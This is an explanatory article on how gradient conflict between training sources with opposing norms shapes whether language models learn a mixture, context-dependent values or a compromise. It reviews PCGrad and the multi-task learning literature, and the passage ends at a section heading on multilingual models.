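# Gradient conflict in mixed training data and whether language models learn one consistent set of values

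## How one model is trained on sources that disagree

A large language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that gives a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. During post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and automatic rewards, until it behaves like an assistant. All these data are used to train the same weights, even though the people who produced the data disagree with one another. For example, a catechism and a utilitarian's blog take opposite positions on euthanasia, and one rater marks down a blunt answer that another prefers.

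A model trained on incompatible norms may not learn a single set of values, though researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on the values people intend, often speak as if it does. Such training might produce a middle position, different values in different situations, or just a worse model. The result depends largely on how training combines the data, and a model with only two weights is enough to show the main possibilities.

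A source is a body of training data whose authors or raters share a norm. Suppose two sources discuss whether eating meat is permissible. Source A supplies 70% of the texts on the question, and its authors all write "permitted". Source B supplies the other 30%, and its authors all write "forbidden".

### Loss, gradients and batches

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing. Language models mostly learn from log loss (also known as cross-entropy), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. If the next token is "permitted" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

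The gradient is the direction and size of the change to the weights that would raise the loss most quickly. It has one entry per weight. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Each update to a model's weights draws on many texts, which together are called a batch. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) put the usual batch at roughly one to ten million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used about 3.2 million, and all of Dante's *Divine Comedy* would fill 3.9% of that. A processor cannot hold a whole batch at once, so it works through smaller portions, called mini-batches, and adds up their gradients before updating the weights.

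Even so, one processor would take years. Developers therefore use data parallelism, running many identical copies of the model at once. In the procedure given by the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), each copy computes a gradient from only its own share of the batch. The machines then pool the gradients, and every copy applies the pooled result. In a small example from Avesani and colleagues, eight processors each handle 65,536 tokens. They exchange about 256 megabytes of gradient (one number for each of 128 million weights), and all eight take the same step, so the copies stay identical.

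Splitting the work this way doesn't change the outcome. In a check on a toy network in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the average of four copies' gradients matched the gradient of the undivided batch to within 0.000000015, which is rounding error. So the copies don't become separate models that produce different opinions. If a developer sent A's texts to one group of machines and B's to another, the finished model would be the same as if the developer had shuffled the texts, as long as each text counted equally.

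Whether each batch includes every source does matter. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, trained language models of 750 million weights, some on batches that mixed all the sources and others on batches drawn from one source at a time. The models trained on mixed batches were more accurate on later tests. With mixed batches, A and B both contribute to each update.

### When two gradients conflict

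If training takes one small step on A's texts alone, B's loss changes by about −α(g_A · g_B), where α is the step size and g_A and g_B are the two gradients (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Recon*). The dot product multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds up the results. The step lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. The usual measure is the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

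Yu and colleagues point out that conflict between gradients is not harmful on its own, because the average of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. They argue that conflict causes trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. They designed "gradient surgery", which edits the gradients before averaging them, for this situation.

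Gradient conflict alone does not show that training is going badly. Training on two sources, A and B, converges where their weighted gradients add up to zero. Unless both gradients are zero, they must then point in exactly opposite directions. Successful training therefore ends in total conflict between A and B whenever the model cannot fit both perfectly.

### What the training can produce

The meat example illustrates four possible outcomes. In a compromise, the model blends the two norms into a view that neither group of authors holds, such as that eating meat is tolerable but regrettable. In a mixture, it gives A's verdict about 70% of the time and B's about 30%, without blending them. A model with context-conditioned values follows A's norm in some contexts and B's in others. To do this, it needs a source cue, which is anything in the input that shows which source a text or judgement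 comes from, such as a web address, a language, a turn of phrase or a user's stated religion. In interference, joint training makes the model worse at each source than separate training would.

Learning a mixture of sources A and B also counts as interference when measured by loss, because the model predicts text from each source less well than a model trained only on that source would. Interference is clearer when training on both sources damages abilities unrelated to their disagreement, such as grammar or arithmetic.

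Work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent disagreement among people instead of averaging it away, uses related terms. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three goals. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in a population, which is the mixture described above. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an opinion that 70% of people hold and the model produces 70% of the time. A steerable model takes on a perspective when the context calls for it, which is close to context-conditioned values. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable views in a single answer. It might report that some people permit eating meat and others forbid it, whereas a compromise would blend the two views.

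A model's overall answer rate can be correct even when its answers for particular groups or contexts are wrong. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer some option. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%. The same problem arises in the meat example, where a model that ignores every cue and one that reads every cue perfectly both answer "permitted" 70% of the time over the whole body of data. Distinguishing them requires sorting their answers by context.

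Coherence, meaning agreement among a model's value judgements, has three senses, and a model can be coherent in one sense but not the others.

- Coherence within a context: the model gives the same judgement when someone asks the same question again in the same setting. The mixture fails badly here. Two independent answers contradict each other with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.
- Coherence across contexts: the judgement stays the same when the setting changes in ways that should not matter. A model with context-conditioned values can be perfectly steady in each setting and fail this.
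- Choices that fit one ranking: if the model picks X over Y and Y over Z, it also picks X over Z, so that a single ordering from best to worst accounts for all its choices.

How serious the second failure is depends on the content. Someone who drives on the left in Britain and on the right in France is following one rule, which is to drive as the locals do. But if a model tells one user that eating meat is wrong for everybody and tells the next that it is fine for everybody, the two claims contradict each other, and the only single rule that would explain both is to agree with each user.

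The third sense is harder to satisfy than it looks. Say three equally large sources rank three policies as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Each source is perfectly orderly. A mixture of them prefers X to Y two times out of three, Y to Z two times out of three, and Z to X two times out of three, and no ranking fits those majorities. (This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.)

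### Without a cue, log loss gives a mixture

A model with a single weight, b, and no input identifying a text's source gives "permitted" a probability of σ(b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Under log loss, the gradient on b is this probability minus the target, which is 1 for A's texts and 0 for B's.

When b = 0, the model gives "permitted" a probability of 0.5. A's texts then yield a gradient of −0.5 and B's yield +0.5, so the cosine between them is −1, the maximum possible conflict. Because A has more texts, the average gradient is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2, and a step in the opposite direction raises b. As b rises, the model predicts A's texts better and their gradient shrinks, while the gradient from B's texts grows. Training stops when the probability of "permitted" reaches 0.7, where A's weighted gradient, 0.7 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.21, cancels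 B's, 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21.

The model will answer "permitted" with probability 0.7 and "forbidden" the rest of the time, without qualifying either answer, so 0.7 does not represent a moderate opinion. An operator who always takes the most probable word would never see B's verdict.

The result does not depend on the toy example. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theory. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in the data. When the model has further information, its expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies given that information.

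Large models only approximate this optimum, though there is some reason to think pretraining gets them near it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model systematically gave its likelier outputs too much or too little probability, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should not have that fault. They reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its success rate before reinforcement learning and match it less closely afterward.

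Post-training also changes how models answer contested questions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions about which sources conflict, sampling five answers to each. The pretrained model mostly took one side, while the chat version presented both much more often. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that pretrained models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Knowledge of how people divide does seem to survive post-training, since in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) post-trained models were generally better at stating what share of people would give each answer. The argument from log loss is therefore a guide to the model that pretraining produces. If a chat model answers a moral question the same way every time, post-training may be the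 reason, and the model may still retain the mixture of views it learned in pretraining.

### With a cue, the model learns to read it

The model now has a second weight, w, and a cue, c, which is +1 on A's texts and −1 on B's. The probability of "permitted" becomes σ(b + w × c). The gradient on b is the same as before, and the gradient on w is the gradient on b times c.

With both weights at zero, A's texts give a gradient on (b, w) of (−0.5, −0.5), and B's texts give (0.5, −0.5). The sources conflict on b as before, but they agree on w, because a larger w makes "permitted" more likely in A's texts and less likely in B's. The dot product is −0.25 + 0.25, so the cosine is 0. It stays at 0 throughout training because A's texts change only the sum b + w and B's change only the difference b − w. Although both sources change both weights, neither affects the quantity that the other trains.

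The 70/30 average of the two gradients is (−0.2, −0.5). The first step therefore moves w two and a half times as far as b, so the model mostly learns to use the cue. Later steps keep enlarging w, and the predictions approach 100% on A's texts and 0% on B's, rather than an average of the two, even though the machines average the gradients at every step.

In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) compare averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a pattern that helps with any one part of the data stays in the average even if it is useless elsewhere. They imagine two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions marked by red arrows and the other with the solutions written in by hand. A learner can do well on both books by picking up both shortcuts, without ever learning chess. They call such results patchwork solutions and regard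 them as a defect, since they fail on a third book. Context-conditioned values are a patchwork in much the same sense, and they raise a similar worry because A's and B's texts don't determine what the model will do in a context that resembles neither.

Their remedy is to discard every gradient entry whose sign differs between parts of the data. In the meat example, this would discard the entry for b, where A and B disagree, and keep the entry for w, because the two sources agree only on reading the cue. It would therefore not lead to a single shared verdict.

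Real cues are less reliable. Suppose c points to the right source 90% of the time. Then 63% of all texts come from A and carry an A cue, while 3% come from B and carry an A cue, so "permitted" is correct for 63 of every 66 texts with an A cue, or about 95%. With a B cue, it is correct for 7 of every 34, or about 21%. These are the best available predictions, and the model makes them when b = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 and w = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Here b reflects how common each source is and w reflects how reliable the cue is, and the model combines them according to Bayes' rule.

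| How often the cue is right | "Permitted" when the cue points to A | "Permitted" when the cue points to B | Cosine of the two gradients at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 70% | 70% | −1 |
| 70% | 84% | 50% | −0.72 |
| 90% | 95% | 21% | −0.22 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 2% | −0.02 |
| 100% | 100% (in the limit) | 0% (in the limit) | 0 |

Mixture and context-conditioned values are therefore two ends of one scale, and the cue's reliability determines where a model falls on it. The starting cosine also depends on that reliability. If the cue is right with probability q, the cosine is (r² − 1)/(r² + 1), where r = 2q − 1. Between these ends, the model departs more often from the smaller source's norm. When the cue is 90% reliable, the model departs from A's norm 5% of the time when the context appears to be A's, and from B's norm 21% of the time when it appears to be B's.

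There is evidence that language models benefit from cues of this kind. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents that begin with their web address. One model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average test performance of ordinary training with 33% less data. Addresses scrambled into codes worked just as well, which shows that the address helps mainly by grouping documents by source, which is all that c does in the example.

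However, a model trained with a cue that is always present can do worse when the cue is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested such labels using artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with the labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. The toy model has a milder version of this weakness. After training with a perfect cue, b settles at about 0.42. If the cue is then missing (c = 0), the model outputs "permitted" 60% of the time, which matches no rate in the data. The model trained with the 90% cue outputs it 70% of the time, which is correct.

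### When the model really does split the difference

A true compromise requires a different kind of loss. Suppose the model must output a single rating of eating meat, from 0 (forbidden) to 10 (permitted), and training penalises the squared difference between its rating and the author's. A's authors all give 10 and B's all give 0. The average penalty is lowest when the model outputs the mean, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

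A rating of 7 is a mild approval that nobody in either source expressed. The arithmetic is the same as before, but 0.7 was the probability of giving one of two answers, whereas 7 is itself the answer. A language model that writes its rating as a token and learns from log loss would put 70% of its probability on "10", 30% on "0" and none on "7", so the numerical scale does not cause the difference.

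Squared error does not always lead to compromise either. Waghmare and Ziegel list the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability, among the strictly proper rules, so a model that outputs the probability of "permitted" and trains on squared error would also settle on 0.7 and mean a mixture by it. What produces the blend is squared error on the answer itself. Even then the blend needs ignorance of the source, because squared error targets the mean given whatever the model can see. With a perfect cue the best ratings are 10 for A and 0 for B, and the compromise is gone. (Comparisons between pairs of answers, the usual raw material of post-training, can lead to yet another aggregate, akin to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.)

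### What limited capacity adds

So far, w could grow without limit. A real network has a finite number of weights and much else to learn. Capping w at 1 while keeping the cue perfect is a crude way to represent those limits. The model's best fit is then about 83% "permitted" on A's texts and 40% on B's. It behaves as if the cue were poor, and it again reproduces B's norm less accurately than A's.

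In the extreme case, a model cannot use the cue at all. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". But the model can't see the first word when it chooses between "her" and "his", so if both sentences are equally common, it errs at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that can use more of the preceding words has no difficulty.

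Because a model has a limited number of weights, how often a question comes up also matters. In the meat example, learning a perfect cue lowers the average loss on the question from 0.61 to nearly 0. If the question comes up once in ten million tokens, that reduction is tiny compared with what the same weights could achieve on spelling or syntax. A small model would probably leave rare disagreements as mixtures, and a larger one would probably sort more of them by context, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, and these experiments did not measure it.

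A study by Shi and colleagues bears on the link between capacity and conflict. They located the layers of image networks where gradients conflicted most often and gave each task its own copy of those layers. On a benchmark with two image-classification tasks, this made the network only about 1.5% larger. Accuracy rose from 97.4% to 98.1% on one task and from 88.8% to 89.3% on the other. These gains closed most of the gap with separate networks on the first task and about half of it on the second.

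In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a language model's improvement on some tokens is cancelled by worse performance on others. Improvement slows abruptly early in training, and during that slowdown the cancelled share rose from about 50% to 95%, which alone cuts progress tenfold. They call this zero-sum learning. After the slowdown, there was less of it in larger models, apparently because they had more weights where the gradients from different tokens did not cancel.

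Their finding seems at odds with that of Li and colleagues, who compared whole sources in models of 750 million and one billion weights and found hardly any conflict. Gradients from six domains of English text were mostly aligned, and the cosine between six languages seldom fell below −0.1. Both findings can be true, because the gradients of single tokens point in all directions, while the average over a whole source mostly reflects what it shares with other sources, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. A cosine near zero between two large sources is therefore poor evidence that their writers agree about right and wrong, since a moral dispute, such as one over meat, contributes almost nothing to the average. Li and colleagues add that conflict is common in networks that learn several visual tasks at once.

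## Robot and vision networks trained on many tasks at once

Researchers first studied gradient conflict in networks trained on several tasks at once. A robot controller might have to open drawers and press buttons, and an image network might have to label every part of a street scene and estimate its distance. Training one network on several tasks can reduce the data needed, because a skill learned for one task may help with another. The tasks can also interfere with each other, which the field calls negative transfer.

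Yu and colleagues blamed gradient conflict for much of the difficulty of training one network on many tasks, and in 2020 they published a method for removing it. Their robot results were impressive, but later researchers found that well-tuned ordinary training did just as well. Researchers still disagree about whether gradient conflict predicts worse performance.

### Three conditions for harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the average. Because the surface bends upward along the step, the dominant task improves less than its gradient predicts, and the other task gets worse by more than its gradient predicts. In their two-weight example, ordinary training reached the floor of one task's steep valley and stalled there, before reaching the point where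 the two tasks' valleys meet.

Yu and colleagues also looked for these three conditions in a real network during its first 100 training iterations on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout. Until the network began to learn the second task, gradients that conflicted were usually also very unequal in length.

### How PCGrad works

The method is called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each update it goes through these steps:

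1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. Take one task's gradient, g₁, and compare it with each of the others in random order. If its dot product with another gradient, g₂, is negative, subtract the part of g₁ that lies along g₂. The formula is g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, where |g₂| is the length of g₂. If the dot product is zero or positive, leave g₁ alone.
3. Do the same for every task, always comparing with the others' original gradients.
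4. Add up the altered gradients and step in the opposite direction, as usual.

Suppose tasks 1 and 2 have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Their sum is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g₁, so to first order (ignoring curvature) an ordinary step leaves task 1's loss unchanged. PCGrad changes g₁ to (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g₂, and changes g₂ to (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g₁. The altered gradients add up to (0.5, 1.5). With step size α, task 1's loss falls by about 0.5α, and task 2's loss falls by about α, the same as with the original sum.

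PCGrad's step, (0.5, 1.5), equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂, so a developer could move the model's parameters in the same direction by weighting task 1 a third more heavily than task 2. Later critics proved that PCGrad always amounts to changing the tasks' weights from one update to the next.

Yu and colleagues proved that a single PCGrad step reaches a lower combined loss than an ordinary step if the conflict is strong enough, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. The conflict is strong enough if the cosine between the gradients is no higher than −s, where s = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²) measures how similar their lengths are. This similarity is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. In the example, the cosine is −0.71 and s is 0.94, so the conflict is too weak for the theorem to apply. If g₂ were ten times longer, s would be 0.14 and the pair would meet the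 conflict condition.

### Exactly opposed gradients

When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection removes both entirely, because neither has a component perpendicular to the other. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 0), both altered gradients are (0, 0), and the weights don't move.

Under the method's convergence theorem, for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a small enough step, PCGrad ends up either at the lowest combined loss or at a point where the cosine between the two gradients is exactly −1. At such a point, any small step that helps one task hurts the other. There may be many of these points, each a different trade-off between the tasks, and PCGrad can stop at the first one it reaches, whereas plain averaging keeps moving until the weighted gradients cancel. Yu and colleagues considered stopping this way unlikely in practice, because gradients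 from random batches are noisy and rarely exactly opposed.

That reassurance fails when two sources give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question and nothing in the input tells them apart. Both gradients are then multiples of a single vector, regardless of noise or how many weights the network has. Gradient surgery can find a step that suits both sources only if one exists, and here none does, so PCGrad would leave the answer where it started. In the meat example without a cue, that means 50% "permitted" instead of the 70% that plain averaging reaches. A real batch also contains other questions, so the projection would act on each source's whole gradient, even if the dispute contributed little to it.

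### The robot and vision results

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that earn reward. With PCGrad, one network learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the tasks in the set of fifty. A network given ordinary joint training learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples of experience for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty.

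The gains on images were smaller. The experiment divided CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, into 20 tasks. A single network with PCGrad classified 71% of the pictures correctly, against 67.7% for independent training. Adding PCGrad to a more complex design, which sends different tasks through different parts of the network, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Another test used indoor scenes, in which a network had to label objects, estimate depth and work out which way surfaces faced. A network with PCGrad scored best on eight of the nine measures.

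CelebA contains 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses. PCGrad's average error on it was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for MGDA, a rival method that searches for a step that improves every task. The comparison did not include plain averaging, which later became the main point of dispute.

### Plain averaging catches up

Two groups tested this family of methods against plain averaging in 2022. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad, MGDA and several others with adding up the task losses, on three image benchmarks and on Meta-World. Every method got the standard precautions against overfitting, where a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum.

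The robot result changed because the baseline improved. Kurin and colleagues gave the network a larger memory of past attempts, discouraged large weights, and put the rewards from different tasks on a common scale. With these changes, plain summing matched PCGrad on the ten tasks. On the fifty tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They think the baseline in Yu and colleagues' paper was weak mainly because it did not rescale the rewards. If so, PCGrad was partly correcting an imbalance between tasks, which a developer could fix with less computation. A run on the fifty tasks took about 15 hours with plain summing and more than a week with PCGrad, and on CelebA PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower.

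Kurin and colleagues also tested GradDrop, which looks at each weight separately and, where the tasks' gradients have different signs, randomly discards entries of one sign or the other. When they replaced this with random discarding that ignored the signs, performance on CelebA was nearly the same. They suggest that when such methods help, they do so by making the network harder to overfit. Without any precautions against overfitting, plain summing and most of the special methods quickly drove the training loss on each of CelebA's 40 tasks close to its minimum, so conflict had not stopped the network from fitting them all.

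Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, asked whether any method could improve the whole range of possible trade-offs. They trained small networks to translate English into French and Chinese, a pair they chose because they expected strong interference. They trained 54 of these with plain averaging, one for each combination of nine fixed mixes of the two languages and six learning rates, and plotted the best results as a curve. On this curve, neither language can improve without the other getting worse. The results from PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods they tested all fell on the curve, not beyond it.

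These networks hardly overfitted, with results on training and test data agreeing closely, and a fixed mix still did as well as gradient surgery. The test therefore also covers the case most like language-model pretraining, where data are plentiful and protection against overfitting matters less.

Making the network bigger did help. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. For about the same slowdown, Xin and colleagues could make the network four times as deep, and the deeper networks were better at both languages along the entire curve.

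Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were good enough with proper precautions, but Xin and colleagues found that the best results on street scenes mostly came from giving object labelling less than 20% of the weight. Both groups blame poor tuning for many of the earlier gains, and the published figures for CelebA make this plausible.

| Average error on CelebA | Plain averaging | PCGrad |
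|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | not reported | 8.69% |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.10% | 9.07% |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23% | 9.35% |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73% | 8.89% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8.33% | 8.64% |

The same method's scores vary more between studies than the two methods' scores differ within any one study. Part of this variation comes from which images the networks are scored on. Researchers use validation images to pick the best version of a network, so scores on those images are inflated. According to Kurin and colleagues, Yu and colleagues reported validation scores.

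Shi and colleagues consider conflict harmful, but they found that PCGrad and three similar methods barely reduced how often it occurred. In some of their image experiments, conflict became more frequent. These methods change the current training step, but the next batch produces new gradients, which may conflict just as much.

### Whether conflict predicts negative transfer

Surgery might fail to help even if conflict is harmful, so several researchers have measured the link between conflict and harm directly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, used DomainNet, a collection of images of the same kinds of objects in different styles. The target task was to recognise objects in either paintings or quick sketches, and the images in all the other styles served as extra training data. Starting from the same half-trained network each time, they took one training step on the target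 and extra data together, recorded the cosine between the two sets' gradients, and measured how much the step helped or hurt on new images. Conflict was not strongly correlated with negative transfer, which in some cases was worse when the gradients agreed closely.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a conflicting task can reduce overfitting by slowing how fast the network fits the target task's training examples. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, works in a similar way, and it produced the same pattern when they used it in place of the extra images. The second is that extra data hurt when they make the training set less like the test set. For paintings, a moderate amount of the other images helped but a large amount hurt, which they call weak negative transfer because choosing the right weight for the extra images avoids it. For sketches, every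 amount hurt, which they call strong negative transfer.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) followed whole training runs rather than a single step. They chose target tasks from CIFAR-100, such as telling kinds of fish apart, and trained each one alongside different random sets of other tasks. Throughout training, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient. Runs with more conflict had sharper loss surfaces and noisier gradients, which researchers usually take as bad signs, but accuracy on new images had almost no relation to conflict. The fish task did best when trained with the set of tasks that produced the most gradient conflict.

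Joint training still had a large effect on accuracy in these experiments. When all 20 tasks shared a network, accuracy fell by 8.8 points on fruit and vegetables and rose by 3.9 on large herbivores. These changes appeared early in training, long before the network had finished fitting its examples, and none of the measurements of the training process explained which tasks gained and which lost. Conflict therefore seems to slow the fitting of training data, as Yu and colleagues' account implies, but it explains little about the finished network.

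Mueller, Andrews and Dredze had found much the same in text in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022). They trained T5, a Google language model that takes in text and produces text, on two collections of language tasks, once with a separate output component for each task and once with every weight shared. Joint training lowered average scores by nearly 2.5% on one collection and raised them by 8–10% on the other, with little difference between the two designs. The designs also had similar amounts of conflict in gradient direction, and differences in gradient length did not predict which tasks would suffer.

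The dispute was still open in 2025. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, describe the role of conflicting gradients as a matter of debate and take a position between the two sides. They kept the usual view that conflict contributes to negative transfer when tasks train jointly, and pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had studied a different arrangement, in which only one task counts. But when they gave each task its own copy of the most conflicted layers, the remedy that Shi and colleagues recommend, their image transformers overfitted. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

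### Conflict in large language models

By 2026 researchers were also measuring gradient conflict in language models during post-training, and their results disagreed too. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct mathematics, working code or good conversation. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery (2026)* reports that gradients from chat and mathematics conflict, much more in some parts of the model than in others, and applies PCGrad's projection to each part separately. *To Mix or To Merge (2026)* reports that interference between domains was not significant. In its experiments, training on mathematics, coding or science improved performance on the other two. A single model trained on five domains also did about as well as a merger of five specialists, and took 58% as much computing time to train.

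The choice of domains could explain part of the disagreement, since mathematics, coding and science all reward careful reasoning, while chat often rewards something else. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four domains together did clearly worse than separately trained models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, but the gap was smaller in code.

Measuring gradient conflict over a whole model can hide conflict within its parts. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained another 4-billion-weight model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage and fell to 57.7 after the last two stages. Yet when they trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering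 stayed near zero, because steady conflict in some parts of the model and steady agreement in others cancelled out.

Ding and colleagues divide the damage to an earlier skill into two terms. If later training moves the weights by δ, the loss on mathematics changes by g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient for mathematics and H describes how the loss surface curves along the way. A model that has just learned mathematics has a small g, so the first term, which gradient conflict captures, may also be small. The second can still be large if δ points in a direction where the surface curves steeply. In the directions Ding and colleagues singled out, the curvature was four to seven times that of comparable random directions. This result supports Yu and colleagues' condition about curvature more than the one about direction. The damage was also easy to repair, since a short return to training on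 mathematics brought the score back to 66.0 with little change elsewhere.

The order of training can matter more than whether the tasks conflict. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, taught a model with 1.5 billion weights mathematics, science, logic and coding by supervised fine-tuning (training it to imitate worked answers). When the model learned the four tasks one after another, its accuracy ended up 23.1% below its starting level on average. Most of the drop came from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. When the same tasks were mixed together, accuracy rose by 7.4%. In mixed batches, examples from each task immediately counteract changes that would badly damage performance on it.

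Reinforcement learning did not cause this collapse. Its weight changes for different tasks were almost perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.00001, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the cosines ranged in absolute value from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Its changes were also more than a hundred times smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning. Their size may matter as much as their direction, since small changes do little damage in any direction.

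### Labelled tasks and unlabelled disagreements

Most of these experiments differ importantly from a conflict of norms because the network always knew which task it was doing. Yu and colleagues gave their robot controller a code for the current task, and the image networks had a separate output for each one. This is equivalent to text in which every example has a perfect source cue. The right answers were also compatible. A face can have both glasses and grey hair, and the depth of a street scene doesn't contradict the labels on its objects. A large enough network could satisfy every task completely, and ordinary networks came close on CelebA's training images.

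Interference in such cases comes from limited capacity or imperfect training, and Xin and colleagues found that a bigger network can reduce it. But added capacity can't remove a disagreement between writers who answer the same question differently when no cue tells them apart. If a reliable cue exists, the disagreement becomes two labelled tasks, and the multi-task results suggest that a network with spare capacity can learn to follow each norm in its own context, even if the gradients conflict during training.

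Comparing two bodies of text is also not enough to measure such a disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning (2026)* examined networks that predict properties of drug molecules. When the gradients for two properties came from the same molecules, their similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with how the properties were actually related. The correlation weakened as the researchers used increasingly different molecules for each property, because the gradients then reflected differences between the molecules. The same problem would affect gradients from a religious forum and a philosophy journal, so a researcher would need both communities' answers to the same questions to find out whether their norms conflict.

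In one experiment with T5, Mueller and colleagues left out the short tag they normally put before each text to show which task it belonged to. The model then had to guess the task from the text, which was hard because most of the tasks presented a pair of sentences and differed only in what they asked about them. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 68% to 51%, about the level of random guessing. A model trained on that task alone, also without a tag, scored 59%. The gradients conflicted slightly less without the tags, even though the model did worse on almost every task.

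## Models trained on many languages

A model can tell Hindi from Spanish within a word or two, so training on many languages closely resembles the meat example with a perfect cue. People who write in different languages also differ, on average, in what they approve of. If the example is a good guide, a large multilingual model should lose little by learning its languages together, and it should answer a moral question roughly as people who write in the question's language would. The first prediction has held up as models have grown, but the second mostly hasn't. Many models change their answers with the language, but seldom towards the views of its speakers.

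There was always reason to doubt the second prediction, because the language people write in predicts their words much more reliably than their beliefs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used representative surveys in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide disagreement within every country.

### Interference between languages

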